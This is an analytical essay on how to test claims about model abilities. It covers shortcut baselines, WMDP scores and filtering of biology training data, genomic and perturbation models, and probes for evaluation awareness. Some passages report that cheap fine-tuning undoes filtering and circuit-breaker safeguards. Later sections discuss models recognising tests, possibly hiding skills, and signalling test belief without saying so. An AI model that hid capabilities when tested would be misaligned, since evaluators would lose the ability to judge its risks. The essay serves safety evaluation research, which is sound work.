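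Shared shortcuts are part of the reason. Models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD. But TriviaQA was also the best dataset for exposing the shortcuts, so sharing them cannot be the whole explanation. It helps to run the weakened baseline on the new data as well. Transfer is strong evidence against a shortcut only if the baseline that uses it fails on the new data, as the word-count classifier did when McKenzie and colleagues tested their probe on new datasets.

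A claim about an ability also needs evidence from other kinds of tasks. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that an ability such as reasoning gets its meaning from its relations to many tasks and other abilities, and recommends that researchers set out these relations before they build a test. For example, a model that understands who did what to whom in a report should also be able to summarise the report correctly and choose the right translation. The best-developed accounts of such relations come from human psychology, and Freiesleben acknowledges that they may not fit language models.

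### Intervening inside the network

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for the parts that process a shortcut. Eshuijs and colleagues ran GPT-2 on a review containing one of the planted names and replaced the activations of one component at a time with those produced by a neutral name. Replacing the activations of a few attention heads near the end of the network had the largest effects. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, and these heads responded to the name and pushed the model towards a label, regardless of the rest of the review.

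With these heads switched off, a misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. This is much stronger evidence that the model relies on the shortcut than a baseline's score is, because the experiment removed most of the shortcut's effect from the model itself and left its other performance almost unchanged.

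Switching parts off can miss a backup component, so Mueller recommends also activating a component where it would normally be inactive. Eshuijs and colleagues did something similar by copying the activations caused by the "negative" name into positive reviews that contained a random name. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 72.1%. When the reviews contained the "negative" name itself, accuracy was 63.5%. The pathway they found therefore accounted for a little more than half of the name's effect on these reviews.

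The researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the shortcut, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. In a model trained on ordinary data, researchers would first have to guess the cue, and testing that guess with edited items usually takes less work than searching the network.

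## Testing claims about dangerous capabilities

Much of the public research on hazardous knowledge relies on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). It has 4,157 four-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. Publishing a list of dangerous facts would be hazardous, so experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to those facts, borders on them or forms one component of them.

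### What a WMDP score can show

Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. They do not treat a high score as proof that a model is unsafe, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into the series of steps that an attack requires.

A low score suggests ignorance only if the model tried to answer and could handle the format. A high score may not reflect knowledge either, because many of the questions can be answered without it. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for guessing.

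### The 405 guessable questions

To find more of these shortcuts, O'Brien and colleagues gave three models the answer choices for all 1,273 biology questions without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. All three answered 405 of the questions (31.8%) correctly, and removing these left 868.

Luck explains few of the removals, since three random guessers would all be right on only about 20 questions. On the 868 questions that remain, the three models' scores when shown only the answer choices work out to 34%, 29% and 27%. These are close to chance, though another model might do better.

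The researchers then used the two sets of questions to judge a safeguard, filtering the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One received unfiltered data. For another, a strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biology keywords. A weak filter did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage it used a classifier to keep flagged documents that looked harmless.

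| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The strongly filtered model scored 15 points above chance on the full test, but only 10 points above chance on the remaining questions. Always picking the longest answer would beat both filtered models on the full test, so their scores there are poor evidence that they know any of the biology.

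However, the split also lowers the unfiltered model's score. With 25 percentage points subtracted from each score to account for guessing, the strong filter removed 46% of the unfiltered model's score on the full test and 47% on the remaining questions, so its relative effect hardly changed. The weak filter's effect rose from 42% to 51%, slightly more than the strong filter's. The difference is about seven questions, too few to show that either filter is better.

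Filtering had its largest effect on the guessable questions, where the strong filter lowered accuracy by 24 points. If the unfiltered model had answered these only from cues such as length, removing biology documents should have made little difference, so some of the 405 questions probably test biology. In several of the examples O'Brien and colleagues print, the choices are full statements about a biological process, and a model with knowledge of the field could pick out the true one without seeing the question. Alternatively, the unfiltered model may have learned from the biology documents what a correct scientific statement sounds like.

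In a further test, the researchers did not show the models the answer choices. For each of 1,076 questions, they calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer separately and counted the most probable one as its choice. The filtered models scored at about chance. Whatever helped them on the 868 questions seems to depend on having the answers side by side in the prompt, and someone asking for help with an attack would not provide a list of possible answers. However, this format is also harder, because a model may have learned a fact and still assign a low probability to the test's wording of it.

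### A model that never saw the data

A model trained on filtered data is also a weakened baseline. It lacks part of the training data rather than part of each input, and the difference in performance between it and the unfiltered model shows how much a capability depends on the removed data. As with any retrained ablation, the two models should otherwise be alike.

To check this, O'Brien and colleagues gave all the models the same amount of training. On a general knowledge test and three tests of common sense and reading, the weakly filtered model stayed within about two points of the unfiltered one. The filter might also have removed examples of multiple-choice questions, leaving the model with less training on the format, so they trained both models further on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about two points on the 868 questions, so less training on the format does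 not explain the gap.

The comparison still can't show which of the removed documents the capability depended on. The strong filter dropped 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage, and its keywords included terms as general as "bioinformatics", so some of the lost accuracy may come from removing ordinary biology. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that models can learn a capability from short passages within documents, so a filter that works on whole documents has to discard a lot of harmless text to remove those passages. The paper tests filters that work on individual tokens instead, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

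If filtering makes no difference, the model may have learned the same thing from other documents. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

Protein databases make it easier to say what a filter removed, because they record which organism each protein comes from. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. These models learn to fill in missing parts of a protein, and researchers can also use them to predict how a mutation will affect it.

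Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The gap on viral proteins grew with model size. From the smallest to the largest model, the average correlation with laboratory measurements of viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered version and by 0.071 for the filtered version. About 36% of the improvement therefore occurred without any viral proteins in training (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). Testing only small models would have made the viral data seem much less important.

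The average also hides large differences between viruses. At the largest size, Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that predictions of mutation effects got worse only for retroviruses, and predictions for two other families barely changed. This test is therefore too limited to support the broad conclusion that the capability depends on viral data.

A filtered model's low score applies only to the released version, which others could modify. Further training on the removed proteins restored the lost performance for about $80 or less, even in the largest model. O'Brien and colleagues' language models resisted up to 10,000 steps of such training, far more than models with earlier safeguards. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a training run of that length would cost less than $100 if the attacker had suitable data.

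### Closed book and open book

Testing a model with and without outside help can separate its stored knowledge from its ability to use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The closed-book version gives a model only the question and choices, while the open-book version adds the abstract, which contains the answer.

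The filtered models did well on the open-book version, so their closed-book failures came from missing knowledge and not from an inability to understand the questions. A different safeguard, called circuit breaking, changes a finished model so that harmful material disrupts its internal activations. Models with this safeguard did poorly even when they were given the answer. Both safeguards failed, separately and together, against an attack that combined further training with open-book access.

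Stored knowledge and supplied text can substitute for each other here, like the words "bandage" and "clinic" in the earlier example. Removing only the stored knowledge therefore lowers the closed-book score but leaves the open-book score high. If a model can search the web, a closed-book test could badly underestimate what it can help with.

The open-book questions mainly test reading, because Claude wrote them to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. A model that passes them may still be unable to find the right paper or combine information from several. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person with the same search tool could look up the answer without the model, which limits how much the model adds.

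The same design can test the effect of extended reasoning. If a model scores 40% when it answers immediately and 70% when it reasons first, the extra 30 points depend on the reasoning. The model may have worked out the answer, or it may only have eliminated implausible choices. Repeating both conditions with the answer choices but without the question would help to distinguish these explanations. If reasoning still added 30 points, much of the gain could come from better guessing.

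### Genomic models and misplaced letters

Some biological models process DNA instead of ordinary text. Biologists often know the rule such a model should have learned, which makes it easier to build a test that requires the rule.

*The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) tests models on a rule about promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell begins to read a gene. In the bacterium *E. coli*, a typical promoter contains two short sequences a set distance apart. Other elements can make up for damage to one of these sequences, but only if they are in the right place. Cheng and Zhang measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a damaged promoter with these elements than to one without them. They also measured how often it gave a higher probability to the version with the elements in the right place than to a control with the same letters but one element misplaced.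 Chance is 50% on both measures.

| Method | Prefers promoters with the extra elements | Prefers the right place |
|---|---|---|
| Five genomic language models | 49–63% | 40–52% |
| Counts of six-letter sequences | 43% | 50% |
| Scoring with fixed positions | 100% | 98% |
| Scoring with relative positions | 100% | 92% |
| Scoring that ignores positions | 63% | 56% |

The genomic models recognised the right place no better than chance, and about as well as the n-gram baseline, which counts short DNA sequences. They seem to have responded to composition instead. In the three models that Cheng and Zhang tested for this, the probability of a sequence rose steadily with its share of the letters A and T, and one of the extra elements consists mostly of those letters.

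The position-specific methods are a different kind of baseline. The main one has only about 100 parameters, but Cheng and Zhang built the rule into it. Its near-perfect score shows that the test is solvable and that the rule is simple to write down. The score does not show that a small model could learn the rule from DNA, so it only weakly supports their conclusion that the large models fail because of their design.

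The large models also failed an easier test. On artificial sequences, all five gave damaged promoters a higher probability, on average, than intact ones. A model that does not recognise an intact promoter probably won't recognise a repair, so the models' failure on repairs may have little to do with position. Cheng and Zhang also conclude that scale makes the bias towards A and T worse, but they base this on two models that differ in design as well as size.

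### Adding up the effects of two genes

Researchers hope that models trained on measurements from millions of cells will predict how a cell responds to switching a gene on or off. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep learning models with very simple rules. Five were foundation models, which learn from a large general dataset before researchers adapt them to a task.

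One test involved changing two genes, A and B, at once. The simple rule adds their separate effects:

ŷ(A and B) = y(A) + y(B) − y(neither)

Each *y* is the measured activity of a gene in the cell, and ŷ is the prediction. If the gene's activity is normally 5, and rises to 7 when only A changes and to 6 when only B changes, the rule predicts 8 when both change.

The rule cannot represent an interaction, where two changes together have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. It still had a lower average error than every deep model on 62 pairs of genes, so a low error on this test does not require a model of how genes interact. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then tested for interactions directly, and no model identified them better than a baseline that always predicts no change from an untreated cell. For single genes absent from training, no deep model consistently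 beat either a linear model or the average response to the changes in the training data.

Unlike in many such comparisons, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to review the code, to avoid running the models badly. But they used only four datasets, all from cancer cells. *Systema* later reported much the same result for three established methods on ten datasets, with simple averages as the baselines.

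### When the larger models win

Several replies argue that the choice of measure caused these failures. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* tested 13 measures on 14 datasets, using some controls that should score well and others that should score badly. Common measures such as mean squared error often failed to separate the two groups, and a measure that fails this way cannot show that a full model is no better than its baseline. On measures that did separate them, deep models beat the average and linear baselines, and sometimes the additive rule.

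The amount and kind of data also matter. In *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) tested more than 600 models. Like Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, they found little benefit from foundation models on the same dataset of gene pairs. On a larger dataset, with about 2,000 gene changes in each of four cell lines, some models did much better than simple baselines. In one cell line, the best model closed 77% of the gap between a baseline that predicts the average and the limit set by experimental error.

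That result supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. Cole and colleagues used the foundation models to represent each gene as a list of numbers, then predicted its effect by averaging the effects of the most similar genes in the training data. The best representations came from existing biological knowledge, such as databases of which proteins interact. More complex prediction methods were no more accurate than averaging. The gain therefore seems to come mostly from the information in the representations.

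A simple baseline can also look strong because of how researchers chose the test items. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen found that a majority vote for each gene was right 62–80% of the time on curated data but did far worse on the unfiltered data.

How far a new problem lies from the training data may matter even more. In *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied three versions of a recent deep model. They measured the correlation between predicted and observed changes, and compared each version with a linear model that received the same inputs:

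| Predictor | All new gene changes | Those unlike any in training |
|---|---|---|
| Three deep models | 0.34–0.44 | 0.07–0.14 |
| Linear models with the same inputs | 0.37–0.40 | 0.14–0.16 |
| Average training response | 0.26 | 0.07 |

The best deep model beat its linear counterpart overall, but on unfamiliar changes all three deep models did worse than their linear counterparts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the measured accuracy comes from cases that resemble the training data. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (Sharma and Zelezniak, 2026) likewise reports that a linear model beat earlier methods in cell lines absent from training, at least among methods that don't use outside biological knowledge. But *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains on new gene combinations from a deep model that separates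 the effect of a change from the cell's normal activity. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* considers the matter unsettled, which seems right.

### A database search against 66 models

*ViroBench* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to biosecurity, since it tests models of DNA and RNA on viruses. It compares 66 foundation models with four conventional methods: BLAST and Kraken2, which look for matches in a database of known sequences, and two small neural networks without pretraining, a BiLSTM and a CNN.

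The models had to identify a virus's place in the family tree of viruses, or the type of host it infects. One version of each test used genera (groups of related species) absent from the training data, and another used viruses discovered later. These are the best scores in the main results for all viruses together, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Test | Best conventional method | Best foundation model |
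|---|---|---|
| Host, new genera | 92.5 (BLAST) | 84.6 |
| Host, later viruses | 69.4 (Kraken2) | 56.7 |
| Family tree, new genera | 66.1 (BiLSTM) | 75.9 |
| Family tree, later viruses | 54.7 (BiLSTM) | 64.9 |

Ye and colleagues also report separate results for DNA and RNA viruses. A conventional method came first in all six host tests, so their remark that such baselines "can be competitive in several settings" understates the result. Foundation models came first in five of the six family-tree tests. Because a search for similar sequences predicts hosts better than these models do, good host predictions are weak evidence that a model has learned how viruses infect their hosts.

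The tests that Ye and colleagues link to biosecurity risk measure how well models predict and generate viral sequences, and the CNN is the only conventional method they include. Even a trivial baseline that gives each of DNA's four letters a probability of one quarter would help. It needs exactly 2 bits per letter. On the shortest genome fragments, five of the ten models in the main results needed more than that, and the best needed 1.90 bits. An n-gram model of viral DNA would show how much of the best model's small improvement over this baseline comes from the frequencies of short sequences.

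### Whether the mechanism matters

Someone concerned about misuse might object that testers should measure what a model outputs and leave the study of how it produces those outputs to researchers. On this view, if a model gives an attacker a correct and dangerous instruction, it makes no difference to the victims whether the model reasoned its way there or repeated a memorised paragraph. A search engine can also return a dangerous document without understanding biology.

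Shallow methods can still be dangerous if they work outside the test. A model that has memorised a hazardous text can reproduce it for a user, even if an n-gram baseline predicts the text equally well. But choosing the longest or most scientific-sounding answer works only when someone supplies a list that includes the right one. An attacker who already had such a list would gain little from the model. Before dismissing a score because it came from a shortcut, testers therefore need to check whether the shortcut would work in the situation they are worried about.

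The mechanism matters more for predictions about new problems. Nobody can test every request a model might receive, so a safety decision has to extend the results to untested cases. If a model only recalls published facts, its help should be limited roughly to what the published record covers. If it can work out why an experiment failed, it may help with problems that no document describes. Two models with the same score on a test of known facts could differ greatly in their ability to help with such problems. Zhang and colleagues' results show how large the difference can be. The correlation for their best deep model fell from 0.44 on all new gene changes to 0.14 on unfamiliar ones.

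How much it matters whether a model is recalling an answer or working it out depends on the threat. If information is dangerous in itself, testers should mostly ignore how the model produces it. If the claim is that a model could help develop something new, a score on familiar questions is weak evidence until researchers have also tested the model on unfamiliar ones and run a simple baseline on the same items. A model that fails on the unfamiliar questions could still be dangerous because of what it recalls.

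### Which mistake costs more

A badly built baseline can make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is. Suppose a model scores 70% on a four-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and a well-built choices-only baseline would score 40%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing gives these shares of the model's gain:

| Choices-only baseline | Score | Share recovered | Tempting conclusion |
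|---|---|---|---|
| Often refuses to answer | 28% | 7% | The score is nearly all knowledge |
| Well built | 40% | 33% | Shortcuts could explain about a third |
| Memorised the test during training | 65% | 89% | The score is nearly all shortcuts |

A baseline that refuses to answer leads to a false alarm, while one that has memorised the test hides a possible danger. A baseline that infers the missing question from its knowledge of biology also hides the danger, because testers then mistake real knowledge for a shortcut.

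The direction of the error reverses when the claim is about a safeguard. If researchers undertrain a filtered model, the filter looks more effective than it is, and the developer may release a model that needs more protection. This is why O'Brien and colleagues' check on multiple-choice practice matters.

The two mistakes rarely cost the same. Let *p* be the probability that a model is above a danger threshold, M the cost of missing this and F the cost of restricting a safe model. Restricting the model has the lower expected cost when:

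p · M > (1 − p) · F

If a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, raising the alarm is the better choice whenever *p*, the probability that the model is dangerous, is above 1/21, or about 5%. A baseline result that lowers a tester's estimate of *p* from 60% to 20% would then leave the decision unchanged. False alarms still do harm, because much of the knowledge in these tests is also useful for medicine and for defending computers, and a developer that raised the alarm over every model would learn nothing from its tests.

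O'Brien and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make such weapons. OpenAI likewise treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. A high score from the answer choices alone cannot rule out such help, because a model may know the answers to questions that it could also have guessed. To lower the estimated risk, testers would need to show that the model fails without the shortcut, even when it has search tools and time to reason.

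The case for caution is strongest for models whose weights anyone can download, because a company cannot withdraw copies that other people already have. If it discovers a danger in a model that runs only on its own servers, it can still restrict access or add a filter.

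## Testing claims about evaluation awareness

A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities is little reassurance if the model recognised the test and hid a skill. To look for evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from ordinary use, researchers mainly ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test, or use a probe to look for the distinction in its activations. A good score with either method could come from any difference between the test prompts and the real ones, including their layout.

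### Asking whether a transcript is a test

Needham and colleagues built the best-known test of the first kind for *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine frontier models which ones came from tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' highest AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, which are models that use tools for longer tasks. People scored about 0.92, according to Devbunova. Their lead was smaller on ordinary chats, where *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* lists 0.819 for people and 0.789 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

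These scores show that the transcripts contain cues and that models can use them when asked, but they don't identify the cues. A bag-of-words classifier might also do well, as one did when Das and colleagues used it to separate training texts from other texts without querying a model.

Li and colleagues found that when models judge whether a transcript comes from a test, their scores depend partly on which model wrote it. They took real coding sessions with six models and had each of the six score about 50 transcripts from every model, from 0 (real use) to 1 (test). Since all the sessions were real, the judges should have scored them alike, but transcripts by Claude Opus averaged 0.41, those by GPT models 0.53, and those by Gemini models 0.60. Which model had written a transcript explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores.

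If a study took its real conversations from Claude and its tests from Gemini, a judge could raise its AUROC just by telling the two models' writing apart. Self-recognition does not seem to be the cause, since judges gave transcripts from their own family almost the same average score (0.50) as transcripts from other families (0.52). Replacing the last few messages of each conversation with new ones from the judge did not remove the effect.

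In their main experiment, Li and colleagues asked 12 models about 746 transcripts. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. Li and colleagues did not correct these figures for who wrote the transcripts. They did give each model its own set of up to five questions, chosen using a fifth of the transcripts. This made the comparison fairer, because using the same questions for every model would have understated some models' AUROC by up to 0.08.

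The choice of question can matter far more on particular tests. On a set of software tasks and a set of professional tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked why the request was made, but it answered "test" more than 89% of the time when asked where the same transcripts came from. Both answers are defensible, since a benchmark can reuse a real software bug that somebody once needed to fix. Averaging over several questions hides this difference.

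Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models notice without prompting, since a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot it unasked. The limit holds only if the model answers honestly. Asking may also introduce the idea of a test. That would not affect the AUROC if it raised all scores equally, but it might raise them more for ambiguous conversations.

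### A probe and its three baselines

Probing can test for evaluation awareness without asking the model about it. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They wrote questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?" and completed each one twice, once with "yes" and once with "no". They then used the average difference in activations at the answer as a direction for scoring new prompts. Heidari and colleagues later did much the same with their own pairs.

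To check that the probe had not picked up something trivial, they compared it with three baselines on the same prompts from tests and real use:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe | 0.816 |
| Number of special characters | 0.598 |
| Length of the prompt | 0.584 |
| Random direction at the same layer | 0.517 |

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe detects meaningful features of evaluation awareness rather than simply exploiting spurious correlations. The baselines are too weak to support this conclusion. Each of the two text baselines uses a single number, and the special-character baseline already recovers 31% of the probe's margin above 0.5.

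A rough calculation shows how quickly weak cues add up. If several cues are independent, and each follows a normal curve with the same spread in both groups, their combined AUROC follows from:

z² = z₁² + z₂² + … , where z = Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. It gives 0.21 for length and 0.25 for special characters, so if the two cues were independent, together they would reach an AUROC of about 0.63. About 15 independent cues of this strength would match the probe's 0.816. Real cues overlap, so more would be needed, but a bag-of-words classifier can use thousands.

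A single number can also fail to reveal a strong cue. Suppose every test prompt is 250 characters long, while half of the real prompts are 100 characters long and the other half are 1,000. Ranking by length gives an AUROC of 0.5, yet labeling prompts of 200 to 300 characters as tests classifies every prompt correctly.

The random directions were also at a disadvantage. Nguyen and colleagues built a probe at each of 80 layers and kept the one with the best AUROC on the prompts they used for the comparison. They tried the random directions only at that layer. This probably explains little of a gap as large as 0.3, but they could easily have given the random directions the same choice of layers.

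The two versions of each training question had the same layout, which counts in the probe's favour because it could not have learned about layout from the difference between them. But a direction can still respond to layout in new prompts if the model associates layout with testing. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their probe classified as tests often had more structure or formatting. The probe also gave test-like scores to real users' mathematics questions when these resembled benchmark problems.

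### Crossing format with context

Devbunova's experiment separates layout from context by crossing the two. She built four sets of prompts:

1. Tests in benchmark format came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which contain multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems.
2. Real requests in casual format were the first messages of users' conversations from a collection called ShareGPT.
3. Real requests in benchmark format were ShareGPT messages that DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten to fit benchmark templates. She used only requests that suited such a template.
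4. Tests in casual format were the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of conversational reasoning.

The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the casual requests, so she sorted the prompts into 30 bins by length and drew equal numbers of both kinds from each bin. This left 1,076 prompts of each kind with similar lengths. She also removed answers that DeepSeek-V3 had accidentally included in its rewrites. This clean-up made the layout effect stronger. Before it, the usual probe had labelled only 55–70% of the rewritten requests as tests.

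She then trained two kinds of probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The usual kind learned from only the first two sets, in which format and context always go together. The other learned from all four. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe labelled as tests:

| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
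| Tests, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real requests, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

A classifier that responded only to format would be right on two of the four sets and wrong on the other two, averaging 50%. The usual probe averages 51%. Rewriting requests in a formal, academic tone without a benchmark format had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to format rather than tone. The results were nearly the same at every reported layer.

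This is strong evidence against any probe trained only on benchmark questions and chats, but weaker evidence against Nguyen and colleagues' probe, because its training pairs did not vary in format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports a more direct test of probes like theirs, using Devbunova's prompts in ten Gemma models. The best layer in each model scored between 0.63 and 0.75. A probe that detected only layout could not easily score that high, but picking the best layer inflates the result, and the average over all layers was only between 0.46 and 0.60.

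The second probe's success is harder to interpret, because the probe may have learned to recognise the datasets. Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn context once format no longer reveals it, but all the casual tests came from MuTual, all the real requests in benchmark format came from one rewriting model, and she tested the probe on prompts from the same sources as its training data. The opening line of a MuTual dialogue contains no sign that it belongs to a test, so a person would have little chance of labelling it correctly. The probe's score of 100% on these lines suggests that it recognised their style. The lines were also shorter than the other prompts, because she matched lengths only between the first two sets.

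Her results on safety tests support the same conclusion. Both probes labelled every prompt from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests, as real use. If the second probe had learned what tests have in common, it should have labelled at least some of them as tests.

A simple check would be to train a bag-of-words classifier on the same four sets. If it also scored close to 100%, vocabulary alone could explain the probe's success. A stricter check would hold out whole datasets, for example by training without MuTual and testing on it. Devbunova acknowledges that she used only one model with 8 billion parameters and that some of the datasets are stand-ins.

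The same four sets can also test models that answer a direct question. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports results for 32 open models, the best of which reached an AUROC of only 0.622. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct scored 0.676 on Needham and colleagues' chats but 0.508 on the four sets, where it labelled most prompts in benchmark format as tests, whatever their origin. The MuTual lines probably lower every model's score on the four sets, because understanding them better wouldn't help a model identify them. Asking people to sort the same prompts would show what score is realistic.

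### Awareness and model size

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) applied Nguyen and colleagues' method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They report that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size, meaning that each doubling of size multiplies a model's awareness score by the same factor. If so, developers could forecast awareness in models they have not yet built.

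If a probe for evaluation awareness improves with model size, a length or bag-of-words baseline cannot explain the trend on its own, because its score on a fixed set of prompts does not depend on the model. But larger models may represent layout, topic and writing style more clearly, which would also improve a probe that responded to any of these. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could fit one curve for how well the probe identifies format and another for how well it identifies context among prompts with the same format, and use only the second to describe the growth of evaluation awareness.

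Another problem is that Chaudhary and colleagues score each model by how far its best layer's AUROC is from 0.5, in either direction, so a probe that ranks prompts backwards can count as strong awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026), a later study of smaller models, lists AUROCs for every layer of Phi-3 Medium. The highest is 0.73 and the lowest is 0.22, so the layer furthest from 0.5 ranks prompts backwards. Larger models also usually have more layers, which gives them more chances of an extreme score.

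Chaudhary and colleagues also left the Qwen models out of their main analysis because of unusual patterns, which they attributed to benchmark questions in the training data. The Qwen scores did not rise with size. Excluding them may be justified, but a law that holds after the exceptions are removed is a poor basis for forecasts. The score for GPT-OSS-20B also varied with the template that wraps each prompt, which is another sign of sensitivity to format.

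Later results only partly support the claim that evaluation awareness grows with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* asked 37 open models whether they were being evaluated, and found that AUROC rose by about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in size. Instruction tuning added between 0.05 and 0.17. With probes, AUROC rose with size among the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, from 0.68 to 0.81. But the highest score, 0.86, came from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.72.

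A model's size may affect which cues it uses to recognize a test. Singh and Chaudhary asked six models to decide whether a text came from a test and explain why. The models with fewer than 5 billion parameters cited layout or artificial details, such as made-up names, in at least 90% of their reasons. The two largest, with about 12 to 14 billion, did so in 60–66% of theirs, and more often recalled a known benchmark or reasoned about the purpose of the request.

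Editing the prompts gives better evidence than these stated reasons. Rewriting test prompts to resemble real requests changed the small models' verdicts on 47–60% of them and the two largest models' verdicts on 41–48%. This gap between the small and large models is much smaller than the stated reasons suggest. The rewriting changed more than layout, because it also added realistic details such as a workplace setting.

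### What models mention without being asked

Some models write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. Because they do this without being asked, this evidence avoids some of the problems with both questions and probes. Li and colleagues cite reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of the runs in one set of tests, and that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often.

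A falling rate is harder to interpret. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two versions of Claude. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the rate of unprompted mentions of testing fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

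Both kinds of rate need a comparison with real conversations, because a model that suspects a test in every conversation is not recognising tests. Donnelly and colleagues provide this comparison for Qwen3.5-27B. The model wrote that someone was evaluating it in 14.0% of its responses to HarmBench and 9.5% of its responses to real conversations from the WildChat collection. Some of the WildChat users were probably trying to trick the chatbot, so not all of the 9.5% are mistakes. Even so, the difference of 4.5 points is a much better measure of recognition than the 14.0%.

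Heidari and colleagues compared signs of evaluation awareness in their six models' responses with probe scores. They sampled three responses from each model to each of 1,000 prompts from an honesty test. Between 93.9% and 99.8% of the responses contained no sign of awareness, although probes had separated tests from real chats in every model. Across prompts, the correlation between the probe's score and awareness expressed in the responses never exceeded 0.19. In four of the six models, the correlation was no higher than with a random direction.

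The low correlations partly reflect how rare the statements were. When only 6% of responses mention testing, even a perfect probe could reach a rank correlation of at most 0.41. When 0.17% do, as in the model that mentioned it least, the limit is 0.07. All the prompts were also tests, so the models' recognition of them as tests may have varied little. The comparison with random directions is more informative, and it gives little reason to think the probe's score predicts when a model will mention a test.

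Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a case in which the right answer is known. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was in a test, and to avoid mentioning tests in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations with ten linear probes and two newer kinds of method, all built on the original model. None predicted it reliably. A negative result from a probe is therefore weak evidence that a model has not noticed a test.

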